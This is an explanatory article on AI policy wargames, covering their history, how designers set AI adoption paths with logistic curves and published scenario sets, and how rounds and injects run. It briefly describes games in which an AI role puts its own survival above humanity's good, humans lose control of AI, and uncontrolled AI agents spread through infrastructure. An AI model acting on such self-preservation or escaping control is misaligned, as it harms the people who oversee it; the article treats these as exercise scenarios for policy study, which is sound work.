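# AI adoption paths and timed events in policy and strategy wargames

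## What a policy wargame is, and how AI came into it

In a policy wargame, people play governments, companies or other organisations and make decisions in a fictional future that unfolds in stages. Armies have played wargames for at least two centuries. Since the late 2010s, researchers and think tanks, and more recently AI companies, have run similar exercises about artificial intelligence, mostly to see how people in authority might respond if AI became far more capable or far more widely used within a few years.

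In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes taking part in a wargame with about a dozen people. One played the President of the United States, another played the Chief of Staff, and another represented everyone who works on AI safety. Adler played the AI. The facilitator came from the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems help build better AI systems until they are superhuman by the end of 2027. Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months. At the start, Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values, and the roll went badly. The AI was not malicious, but if its survival conflicted with the good of humanity, Adler had to choose its survival. The AI then grew more capable at the pace set out in *AI 2027*, and the players had to decide how to respond.

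Adler and the others were the players, and each had a role, an actor whose aims and powers the player takes on during the game. The facilitator ran the exercise, released information and decided consequences. In larger exercises, a control team does this work, which the military calls the white cell. Each half-hour was a round, which many organisers call a turn or a move. A round is one cycle of briefing, discussion, decision and consequence, and it covers a stated span of fictional time.

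An inject is a piece of information or an event that the organisers introduce to prompt a decision or change the situation. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Players first learned that China meant to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. They then received an inject in which an American company claimed to have reached it already and wanted the government's support. When a game has many injects, the control team keeps a master scenario events list, a timetable that shows who receives each inject and what response the organisers expect.

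Adjudication is the process of deciding what follows from the players' actions, using dice, a facilitator's judgment or a computer model. After play, the players drop their roles and discuss what happened in a debrief. The organisers may then write an after-action report, which gives their own account of the game and their conclusions.

Designers of AI exercises also have to choose a capability path and an adoption arc. The capability path is what AI systems can do at each date in the game, and in Adler's session it was fixed. The adoption arc is how AI spreads through firms, agencies, armed forces or households. "Adoption arc" is not a settled term. Most authors write "trajectory", "pathway" or "scenario", but those words tend to blur the distinction between use and capability. The distinction matters because a highly capable system that three companies use creates different problems for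 a government than a mediocre one that every employer uses.

### Games, scenarios and forecasts

Wargames, tabletop exercises, scenarios and forecasts produce different kinds of output, but people use the terms almost interchangeably when they talk about the future of AI.

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion of an unfolding fictional situation, usually for civilian emergency planning. The EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises* page defines it as a discussion in which members of an emergency team talk through their roles and responses. The Center for Internet Security's *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Tabletop Exercise Development* (2025) lists the benefits for American state and local governments: identifying gaps in preparedness, improving coordination, and rehearsing a response plan. Events in the scenario, such as a flood or a cyberattack, can follow a fixed timetable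 regardless of what the participants decide.

In a wargame, the players' decisions meet opposition or consequences and so change what happens next. The game produces a chain of moves and counter-moves, along with the players' reasons for them. The term is used loosely. RAND calls its AGI exercises games, but their players recommend a response to the President and then receive a second turn that the designers wrote in advance, which makes them closer to tabletop exercises. Rich Girven, writing for the RAND team, calls them a modified tabletop.

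Scenario planning needs no players. *AI 2027* is a written story, and its writers have since proposed using such stories to test policies. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) suggests trying to write a plausible course of events in which a proposal makes the world better, and noting where the attempt runs into trouble. This produces a coherent narrative and a list of weak points, but the writer has to supply every actor's move and is unlikely to be surprised by an opponent they invented. The economist Thomas Schelling, an early advocate of crisis games, valued them for raising possibilities that a person would never have thought of alone.

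Finally, a forecaster puts a probability on an event, and others can score that number once the date has passed. Scenarios are easy to mistake for forecasts because they carry dates. According to *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the most likely single story had humans losing control at the end of 2027, but the median expectation was around 2030 or 2031. The dates differ because a smooth story leaves out surprises, and some surprises can delay events by much more than others speed them up.

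Suppose ten different upsets could each delay events, independently, with a one-in-ten chance apiece. The story with no upsets has a probability of 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. A story in which one particular upset happens and the other nine don't has a probability of about 4 per cent. The story with no upsets is therefore the most probable single story, but it is still wrong about two times in three. A single run of a game is also just one story, and it depends on who happened to take part. RAND distinguished games from forecasts early. *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games* (Brown and Paxson, 1975) describes a defence planning game that RAND staff played six times in 1962 for orientation and expressly not for forecasting.

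### From the Kriegsspiel to AI

The military wargame was invented in Prussia. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) dates it to the late eighteenth century, though the best-known Kriegsspiel (German for "war game") dates from the 1820s. Two teams fought a battle on a map, which let officers learn to command without risking lives. British officers adopted the practice later in the nineteenth century. Much later, wargames came to include diplomacy, nuclear escalation and cyber operations, and relied less on maps.

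Wargames began to include politics in the 1950s at RAND, where two divisions built rival versions of a "Cold War Game". The mathematicians wanted a game they could express in game-theory matrices. The social scientists thought it absurd to leave out history, culture and psychology, so they let their players act freely in a detailed, realistic world. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study of the RAND archives, compares the results. Players of the mathematicians' game used nuclear weapons several times. In one play, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player representing the Middle East then occupied them both. No one used nuclear weapons in the social scientists' game, and one of its participants recalled that colleagues who argued for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

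The study attributes the difference to realism, which engaged the players' emotions and made them feel responsible. That may be right, but the two games also had different rules and players, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Two games on the same subject, run in the same organisation in the same years, still produced opposite results on whether leaders would use nuclear weapons, which is a problem for anyone who wants to predict the future from a game.

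The social scientists' model spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the State Department. Bloomfield (1959) remarked in *Political Gaming* that people still raised their eyebrows at grown men playing such games, even as the advanced military schools were trying them out. In the 1990s RAND ran "Day After" exercises on nuclear proliferation and information warfare, and it later reused the name for its AGI series.

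By then the method had moved well beyond defence. *A Global Climate-Change Policy Exercise* (Parson, 1996) describes a July 1995 trial on climate policy with 25 participants. Four teams, representing the European Union, Russia, China and the United States, spent one day on negotiations set in 2005 and another on negotiations set in 2020, then a morning criticising the exercise. The scenarios for both years ruled out great wars and technological rescues, because either would have pushed climate change off the agenda. Designers of AI exercises make similar choices when they plan an adoption path.

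Avin and colleagues used role-play to study AI futures and knew of no earlier use of it for that purpose. Over two years they held more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. In the early games, players chose roles, from presidents to advocacy groups, and did whatever they liked over four to eight turns of a year or two each. The facilitator determined both the technical progress and the effects of the players' actions. One game with three players ended in 2035 with American newspapers reporting AGI, unemployment at 17.1 per cent, and a public largely content thanks to a universal basic income. The decimal point in the unemployment figure is misleading, because the figure reflects the facilitator's picture of the world.

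Partly to look at narrower questions, the team then built a tighter game, which became *Intelligence Rising*. Its eight roles were two leaders each for the American and Chinese governments, and the chief executive and head of AI at both Alphabet and Tencent. Players spent a limited stock of "talent" on a tree of technologies, rolling one die for each unit, and a running score called "world chaos" tracked global instability. In almost every game, players kept pushing for more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare, even after earlier advances had proved dangerous. Good outcomes for everyone often required cooperation on safety. But the team had played the new version only a few times, and building a game around a technology tree encourages players to pursue more advanced technology. Avin and colleagues also name the sped-up timeline and the focus on powerful actors as limitations.

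The format spread quickly in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) exercise presented AI crises to participants at a symposium in Washington. Animal advocates ran the *AI 2027* exercise once unchanged, then rewrote it to test their own strategies; *AGIxAnimals Wargame* describes four rounds over three hours in Warsaw. At RAND, Girven counted 52 two-hour runs across nine scenarios in a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or about thirteen players per run. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts its total in the hundreds on its page for the "Day After" AGI Games. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that by October 2026 executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately gaming out the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe.

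### When a game is worth the trouble

The standard argument for playing a game rather than building a model or convening a panel of experts comes from Edward Parson, who ran the climate exercise and wrote a much-cited chapter called "What Can You Learn from a Game?". As Avin and colleagues summarise it, role-play suits high-stakes problems in which the outcome depends on the interacting decisions of several parties, nobody has a clear list of the available options, and many complex organisations may have to work together.

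Parson (1996) explains the reasoning behind this in *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* Anyone building a formal model must first decide which actors, choices and effects to include. If nobody understands those things yet, the model fixes one definition of the problem by default and gives precise answers to what may be the wrong question. Expert panels can in principle ask broader questions, but those that report to governments soon learn to avoid topics that offend one of them, such as speculation about how a particular country would behave. In a game, a player who thinks the designers left out an action can take it. Because the players decide separately, the result can surprise everyone, including the designers.

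This argument supports trying games on poorly understood problems, but it doesn't show that they work. Parson acknowledges this, noting that the failures of other methods would equally support consulting oracles. An apparent insight from a game may prove wrong, already familiar, or an accident of the design. Parson judged the gains from the early environmental exercises real but modest. The case for games also weakens as a problem becomes better understood. Data and a model are better suited to studying how fast a known product spreads through one industry. Parson had in mind problems more like predicting what a finance ministry would do if tax receipts from office work collapsed.

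### What a game is for

*Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) lists three benefits of the RAND games: education, testing a strategy before it is used, and identifying problems for research. Games can also persuade, though organisers advertise this use less. Each use requires a different kind of evidence, and a game that succeeds at one may be worthless for another.

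A wargame used for training succeeds if participants do their jobs better afterwards, so the scenario doesn't have to be likely. OpenAI takes this view of its own exercises, telling Curi that it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Using a wargame to teach decision makers the substance of a problem is harder to justify. A blog summary of Parson's chapter, *Parson: What Can You Learn from a Game?* (2007), quotes the objection that such teaching presumes the designers have grasped the essence of the problem, and that the participants don't understand other, weightier factors better than the designers do. That is a large presumption for AI adoption, where a hospital manager may know more than any analyst about why a tool sits unused.

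A game can meet a lower standard when it is used for exploration, because people can check what they discover by other means. Parson retells a case of Schelling's in which a military planner, during an exercise about a Soviet invasion of Iran, realised that Tehran held ten times as much usable jet fuel as anyone had assumed, since households cooked with kerosene. One run was enough, because people could check the kerosene supply whether or not they found the invasion scenario plausible.

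A single defeat in a wargame is informative if it exposes a flaw in the plan that would also exist outside the game, but a plan that survives has only survived those opponents under those rules. RAND built a board game to test plans that fed into the 2018 US National Defense Strategy, and one of its designers, quoted in *A Think Tank Just Created a Board Game*, called it a sandbox for candidate strategies. Showing that players *usually* escalate, or that one policy beats another, takes many runs of the same design. Shubik and Brewer (1971) explain why this is difficult in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*. Critics fault free-form games because nobody can replicate them, while rigid games exclude any branch the designers did not foresee.

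Wargames have done the most damage when used to persuade. Parson cites the rigged wargames that misled senior Japanese commanders into authorising the attack on Midway in 1942. Even an honest game can mislead, because the experience is vivid and people trust a lesson they have lived through more than one run can justify. The AI companies' planning in 2026 also involves persuasion. Curi reports that it centres on educating members of Congress, and that executives hope to shape the laws politicians would turn to after a disaster. An official who hears in such a briefing that "the exercise showed" something should ask who wrote the scenario, who picked the players and who decided the outcomes, because any one of those choices can produce the conclusion.

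## How designers set the path of AI adoption

The designers of an AI wargame have to choose both a capability path and an adoption path, and the adoption path is easier to skip. For example, a briefing announces a system that outperforms most accountants, and within minutes the players are discussing what to do about a million unemployed accountants. Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic, says in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that AI may do amazing things but won't affect the economy if nobody uses it.

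Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, calculate how much of the economy's work AI performs by multiplying the share of tasks that AI can affect by the share of cases in which people actually use AI for those tasks. If AI can review contracts, for example, the second figure is the share of contract reviews that involve it. For mid-2026 they put the two figures at 14 and 10 per cent, so AI performs about 1.4 per cent of the work. In their most extreme case for 2030, the figures are 50 and 60 per cent, and AI performs 30 per cent.

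A game that raises only one of these figures understates the disruption, and its players would reasonably prepare for a mild one. If capability rises to 50 per cent while use stays at 10 per cent, AI does 5 per cent of the work. If use rises to 60 per cent while capability stays the same, AI does about 8 per cent. Players can also overestimate the disruption. Those who hear only that AI can do half of all work, and assume that everyone uses it wherever they can, will prepare for a shock two-thirds larger than the most extreme case in the paper.

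### Fixed, alternative and movable arcs

In the simplest design, every group plays through the same fixed sequence of events. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players first respond to a massive cyberattack that the government is struggling to attribute. In the second turn, about a week later in game time, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are behind the attack and are spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide. This happens regardless of what the players recommended in the first turn. Predd and colleagues ran the scenario four times with different people, and they kept the format short so that they could repeat it with many kinds of participant. Repetition is the best reason to fix the sequence, because differences between groups' recommendations then can't come from the scenario. The drawback is that no group finds out whether a better first decision would have slowed the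 spread.

*AI 2027*, which supplied the capability path in Adler's game, is also a single detailed path, with one alternative branch that its writers added to show a more hopeful ending. The writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, so what players did in those exercises helped shape the path that later players had to follow. A later game that seems to confirm the scenario is therefore not fully independent evidence for it.

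A second design runs the same question through several adoption paths. In spring 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, spent a full day on a range of AI futures, which formed the basis for CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. The Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust used a slow and a fast scenario in their economic exercises. Comparing paths shows which decisions depend on the speed of adoption. If a labour ministry chooses the same retraining budget under slow and fast adoption, it can debate the budget without settling how fast adoption will be. But each extra path takes time from the others, and players who see three in a row tend to treat the middle one as the forecast.

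In the third design, the players' choices change the arc. Players of Intelligence Rising do this for capability by deciding where research effort goes. An adoption game can let them do the same for adoption through a subsidy, a liability rule or a ban on government purchases. Only this design makes adoption part of the wargame itself. It is also the hardest to build, because designers need a rule that turns each decision into a faster or slower arc, and they have little evidence on which to base one. If a subsidy doubles the speed of adoption in the game, that result reflects the designers' assumption about subsidies.

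### A curve for the control team

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. A few firms try the technology, others copy them, and growth slows once most of the firms that could benefit have adopted it. The logistic curve is the usual formula for this:

A(t) = K / (1 + ((K − A0)/A0) · e^(−rt))

Here A(t) is the share of firms using AI t years after the game's starting date, and A0 is the share at the start. K is the ceiling that adoption approaches but never passes, r is the growth rate, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Adoption grows by roughly a fraction r of its current level each year while it is far below the ceiling, and growth slows towards zero as it gets close.

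In an invented exercise for a labour ministry, with illustrative numbers, 10 per cent of firms use AI at the start (A0) and the designers set the ceiling (K) at 80 per cent, so (K − A0)/A0 is 7. The game has two rounds of two years each. The designers prepare a slow arc with r = 0.4 a year and a fast one with r = 1.0. They also prepare a version of the slow arc that players can change, with two rules. If the players subsidise adoption after the first round, r rises to 1.0. If they make firms liable for AI errors, the ceiling falls to 40 per cent.

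| Arc | Start | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (r = 0.4) | 10% | 19% | 33% |
| Fast (r = 1.0) | 10% | 41% | 71% |
| Slow, then a subsidy | 10% | 19% | 56% |
| Slow, then a liability rule | 10% | 19% | 27% |

The two arcs differ in shape as well as height. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling. The fast arc reaches that point just before the end of the first round, when adoption is growing by 20 percentage points a year, and most of the change is over by year four. The slow arc reaches it just before year five, after the game has ended. Players on the slow arc see adoption speed up in every round but don't see where it levels off, so their ministry may need a plan for year six more than one for year four.

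The control team also has to say whether its adoption figures count firms, employees or tasks. According to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), about one firm in four used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms did. Korinek and colleagues start from a survey in which 18 per cent of American firms used AI in late 2025, or 32 per cent if larger employers are given more weight. They set use at only 10 per cent of the cases in which AI could help, because firms that have adopted it use it for few tasks and only some of the time. A minister who hears that 71 per cent of firms use AI cannot tell from that figure whether AI has transformed the labour market or those firms make little use of it.

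Few people have an intuition for r. It is easier to choose a plausible share for the final year and work backwards, which is how Korinek and colleagues build their curves. If adoption should reach A(T) after T years, then

r = (1/T) · ln[((K − A0)/A0) · A(T)/(K − A(T))]

where ln is the natural logarithm. They assume that use rises from 10 per cent in mid-2026 to 20, 40 or 60 per cent at the start of 2030, with a ceiling of 100 per cent. That gives growth rates of about 0.23, 0.51 and 0.74 a year. They are counting uses of AI rather than firms, so the comparison is rough, but the invented ministry's fast arc is steeper than the most extreme of the three.

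### Choosing which uncertainties to vary

Designers can borrow an adoption path from a published set of scenarios instead of inventing one. Two European sets treat adoption in opposite ways.

The Government Office for Science built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. The team picked five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that were important to the future of AI and hard to predict, and gave each an axis between two extreme outcomes for 2030. Choosing one end of each axis gives 32 possible combinations. The team discarded the implausible and incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

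The 2026 edition has six critical uncertainties: capability, distribution and model access (who controls the leading systems and who can use them), security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Labour displacement used to be part of adoption, but the office separated them to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs. Each of the five new scenarios has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty and belongs to one of three capability trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off.

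| Scenario | Trajectory | Capability | Adoption | Labour displacement | Pace of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 1 | 1 | Like electrification |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 3 | 3 | Like the internet |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 4 | 2 | Like smartphones |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 5 | 4 | Unprecedented |
| Take-Off | Takes off | 5 | 4 | 5 | Unprecedented |

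The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios have equally capable AI. Adoption is higher in Open Frontier because firms can download good models and adapt them cheaply, while in Slow Burn public opposition, legal liability and unreliable systems hold firms back. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also have the same capability score, and their adoption scores differ by only one point, but displacement is 2 in Augmented Growth and 4 in Transformation Economy. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Take-Off has by far the strongest AI but scores lower on adoption than Transformation Economy.

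The scores are hard to convert into percentages. A 1 for adoption still means widespread use, because use was already widespread in 2026, and the axis also covers how much autonomy people give the systems. The scores are useful for spotting assumptions that don't fit together. The 2023 scenario about mass job losses had an adoption score of only 3. The office raised it to 5 in the new edition, reasoning that a great many firms would have to adopt AI before displacement could become widespread.

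The scenarios leave out any action by the UK government so that officials can test their own policies against them. Designers can therefore use them as ready-made, fixed paths of AI adoption. But if players can tax, subsidise or ban AI, the control team has to work out how those actions would change the path.

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenario set for its own planning. It assumed high capability because its main question was how the health system would deploy and govern advanced AI and who would capture the value. It used Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and tested its versions in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. Fixing capability and studying adoption makes sense for a health service, but all three scenarios score 4 or 5 on adoption in the original set. The department would have had to write its own scenario in which hospitals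 have excellent AI but hardly use it.

For *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began with 25 candidate parameters that could change important policy decisions. It kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another, including whether AI agents can do economically useful work, whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, and whether one developer is a year ahead of its competitors. Each parameter was either true or false, which gave 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised the stories with 20 outside experts. The published version has five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings. It organises them by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised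 or decentralised.

When the Centre cut its parameters from 25 to nine, it dropped those for quick uptake of AI, defined as more than a billion people using it every week, and job loss, defined as a rise of at least five percentage points in American unemployment. It called both "downstream", meaning that they depended mostly on other factors such as capability and competition between developers.

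That choice is reasonable for a game about an arms race but poor for one about work. The two discarded parameters, uptake and the effect on jobs, can also vary independently. The Government Office for Science reports that ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, close to the Centre's threshold for quick uptake. Korinek and colleagues, writing almost a year later, still describe the effects on the labour market as relatively muted. A designer who derives both parameters from capability will miss a world in which AI use is nearly universal but very few people have lost jobs to it.

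### From an arc to growth and jobs

Players in an economic game need figures for tax receipts, wages and unemployment as well as for adoption, and someone has to calculate or invent them. The model by Korinek and colleagues, published by the Anthropic Institute, is one way to calculate them. Capability and use each follow a logistic curve from the same starting point in mid-2026, and the model multiplies the two to calculate economic results for the start of 2030.

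| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Cases in which people use it | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work that AI performs | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 0% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
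| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. Cognitive workers are those in management, professional, sales and office jobs, who make up about 62 per cent of American employees. In the substantial case described in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, yet people still do most knowledge work without it. This is why the two curves need to be separate.

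The differences in the table reflect more than adoption. From the modest case to the extreme one, AI also becomes more productive at each task, automates more of the tasks it is used for instead of assisting workers, and creates fewer new tasks for people. Displaced workers also find it harder to change occupation. A group that plays the modest case and then the extreme one can't tell which of these changes caused the unemployment.

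The unemployment figure also depends heavily on how quickly wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme case with the same path of capability and use but different assumptions about wages in cognitive jobs. If wages adjust freely, total unemployment is 3.1 per cent, lower than it would be without AI, and cognitive workers earn 42 per cent less than they otherwise would. If wages are very rigid, unemployment is 15.2 per cent, and those who keep their cognitive jobs earn slightly more than they would have without AI. An inject announcing 12 per cent unemployment therefore depends on an assumption about wages as well as about AI. A labour ministry would need to provide unemployment benefits if wages are rigid, but support people who are still working if wages adjust freely.

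The published scenario sets also disagree on whether mass job displacement comes with a boom. In the extreme case, GDP grows by 15 per cent a year. In the British Transformation Economy scenario, unemployed people spend less, profits flow overseas, and growth falls. The American model can't produce that result because job losses don't reduce demand in it. It also leaves out business cycles and policy responses. Players can supply the policy responses, but before the game starts, designers have to decide whether job losses reduce demand, because that determines whether the finance minister has money to spend.

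Some of the economists who read an early draft thought the extreme case was better treated as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed. Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults separately about AI's capability and its use. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of eight listed tasks as well as a professional by 2030, and expected people to use it for 40 per cent of what it could do. A designer could ask players the same two questions before a game to learn their assumptions, and the control team could then pick an arc that challenged those assumptions.

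### Staying close to the present

Some designers avoid plotting a long path of AI adoption by setting the game 12 to 18 months ahead and keeping everything except AI constant, so the players have the same government, laws, budgets and alliances as they do today. RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, has a similarly short horizon because of its twelve-month Chinese deadline.

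The main advantage of changing only AI in a scenario is that the players already know the rest of the world. A civil servant can say which office would handle a problem and roughly how long it would take, and players don't spend time disputing invented events, such as the result of a 2029 election. If players do something unusual, AI is the most likely reason, because the designers changed nothing else.

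However, adoption changes little in 18 months. On the invented ministry's slow arc, the share of firms using AI rises from 10 per cent to about 17 per cent in that time, and even on the fast arc it reaches only 31 per cent. The Anthropic Institute's cases present the same difficulty because they diverge almost entirely after 2027. At the start of 2028, AI performs about 2 per cent of the work in the modest case and about 7 per cent in the extreme one. Two years later, the shares are 4 and 30 per cent. A game set 18 months after the starting point would end just before the cases became very different.

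A near-future setting therefore works best for a sudden event, such as a cyberattack or the announcement of a new system. It works poorly for studying slow changes in employment unless the designers start with adoption already high. Holding the world constant also becomes less believable as the AI in the scenario becomes more powerful. A system that could replace most office workers would affect stock markets and election campaigns well before the 18 months ended.

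### Where arcs break

None of the three published sets assigns probabilities to its scenarios. The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as outside its scope, the Centre for Future Generations considered including them but decided against it, and Korinek and colleagues give none. Peter McCrory, one of the Anthropic economists, says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the scenarios are "not predetermined". Without probabilities, players tend to give each arc equal weight, even though the designers may have chosen the arcs for reasons unrelated to likelihood. The Centre, for example, left out worlds in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it thought the misuse cases were more useful to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it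 thought these worlds unlikely.

There is a reasonable argument for not assigning probabilities to adoption arcs. *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes robust decision making, a method in which planners generate thousands of scenarios and look for policies that do well in almost all of them. Five carefully written stories are too few for this method. With a formula, the labour ministry's analysts could test a retraining policy against several hundred combinations of r and K, find the region where it fails, and use the game to play two arcs from that region. Anyone who wants a forecast from the results will still have to weight the arcs by probability.

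Designers often assume that adoption follows capability before they have drawn any curve, which makes the assumption harder to spot. The Government Office for Science states openly that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI leads to more use, since better reliability builds trust and opens up new applications. It also warns that legal, organisational and cultural barriers could keep adoption low anyway, and cites research in which 90 per cent of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even where they rated the AI's advice as better. If that preference lasts, a game that raises adoption after every technical advance will overstate adoption in the services where governments employ the most people. A simple check is to include one arc with high capability and low adoption and see whether the players' plans still make sense.

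A smooth adoption curve leaves out stalls and the political pressure they create. Suppose the labour ministry's fast arc reaches 41 per cent after two years, and then a serious AI failure in payroll software stops new adoption for a year. Growth then resumes and adoption reaches 59 per cent by year four. A smooth logistic curve with r of about 0.75 also goes from 10 to 59 per cent in four years, but it passes through 31 per cent in year two and 46 per cent in year three. Both curves start and finish at the same levels, but on the stalled one ministers spend the third year under pressure to abandon a retraining programme that no longer seems necessary, and they need it again twelve months later. The control team can create a stall by keeping t constant for a round. The Government Office for Science recommends a similar exercise, in which officials pick a trend they expect to continue and ask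 what happens if it doesn't.

Real AI progress can also make a setting outdated before anyone plays it. The Centre for Future Generations stopped updating its scenarios in April 2025 and warned that even one or two months could change the expected course substantially. In its Plateau scenario, shortages of data and investment have flattened AI progress by late 2026, but progress did not flatten. The UK Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, which evaluates AI models, showing that the length of software tasks leading models can complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The office developed its own first set of scenarios in 2023 and published it in April 2025, but by 2026 it had replaced "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn" because it no longer thought AI likely to disappoint conclusively.

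Plateau's assumptions about adoption have held up better. The scenario assumes that companies take years to fit AI into complicated business processes. This is consistent with British data, in which one firm in four uses AI and most employees in those firms do not. A designer with an ageing scenario may be able to replace the capability path and keep much of the adoption path. Dating the setting from the day of play ("eighteen months from today") also helps keep a scenario current, provided someone updates the briefing in the last few weeks before the game.

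## How rounds and injected events work

Players see one point on an adoption path at a time. They decide what to do, learn what followed, and then see the next point. The organisers choose how far apart the points are and what players face at each one.

The invented labour-ministry exercise has rounds at years 0, 2 and 4. The first two cover two years each, and the last ends the game. Suppose each round takes 75 minutes and there are three teams: the labour ministry, an employers' federation and the trade unions. The control team plays everyone else, including the finance ministry, the statistics office, the newspapers and individual companies.

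### One round, step by step

The round at year 0 starts with a ten-minute briefing. The control team tells the players that 10 per cent of firms use AI, unemployment is low, and no law deals with AI at work. Each team also gets this in writing, so that players don't lose time arguing about what the briefing said.

Players then have five minutes for questions. The control team answers them, or replies that nobody in the fictional world knows. A note-taker should write the questions down because they may identify figures that the real ministry does not collect, such as how many clerks have lost their jobs. In cybersecurity exercises, questions can also prompt the facilitator to reveal new information. In an example from *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (Hays and White, 2024), a player offers to check the firewall logs, and the facilitator then reveals any traces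 the attack would have left there.

Next, each team discusses the situation on its own for 25 minutes, and then the teams bargain with one another for 15 minutes. The employers might offer to avoid layoffs in return for a subsidy. The private discussion comes first because a team that starts bargaining before it knows what it wants tends to adopt the other side's proposal.

Teams have ten minutes to write down what they will do, what it costs, who is responsible and what they expect to happen. Organisers often leave out the expectation, but without it they can't tell later whether a result surprised anyone. All the teams hand in their decisions at the same time, so nobody can react to a move from the same round. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) uses this rule in a game about two fictional countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, that both want the same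 province. Each leader submits a plan without seeing the other's, and the moderator works out what happens when both are carried out.

In the last ten minutes, the control team announces the consequences and updates the situation, which becomes the briefing for year 2. The US government's guidance for emergency exercises, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), lets designers script the consequences of players' actions beforehand or decide them during play.

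### Dividing the participants

The simplest arrangement is a single committee that advises one minister. It shows which arguments win, what evidence officials ask for, and who believes they have the authority to act. But no opponent exploits a bad decision, and junior members may defer to the most senior person. Even a committee of twelve produces only one decision per round.

Rival teams test one side's plan against another side with different aims. In the ministry exercise, officials may favour an adoption subsidy until they hear what the unions want in return. But players often exaggerate their roles. A civil servant playing a union leader may be far more hostile than a real one would be, and the ministry team will then prepare for a fight that is unlikely to happen.

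Organisers can also give each team different information. Suppose the employers' team knows that its members plan to replace a third of their clerical staff next year, while the ministry has only last quarter's statistics. The game then shows whether the ministry gets the information, and what the employers want in exchange. Hogan and Brennen's software does this by keeping a separate, possibly incomplete record of the game for each player. Human organisers can use a folder for each team. The results are harder to interpret, because a ministry that makes a poor decision may have lacked the facts or misjudged them. A second session in which every team has the same facts helps to separate these explanations.

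The 2020 HSEEP guidance suggests seating people by either expertise or organisation. Grouping economists from all three teams would show whether specialists agree on why jobs are disappearing, while grouping labour-ministry staff would show whether the ministry can agree on a policy.

The best group size depends on the task. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues ran exercises at Masaryk University in Brno on a web platform called INJECT, and recommend teams of three in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026). Pairs sometimes had too few perspectives, and in larger groups some people stopped taking part. *HSEEP Volume II*, the American guidance from 2007, suggests a limit of 12 to 15 people per table, mainly to avoid crowding and noise. A policy committee usually needs more than three people because several offices must be present, but its members could draft recommendations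 in threes before the whole group meets.

### The game clock

In a two-year round that lasts 75 minutes, each minute covers about ten days of fictional time, so the 25-minute team discussion covers eight months. Other games move at very different speeds. A round of Adler's game covered only a few months, while Parson's climate exercise jumped fifteen years overnight.

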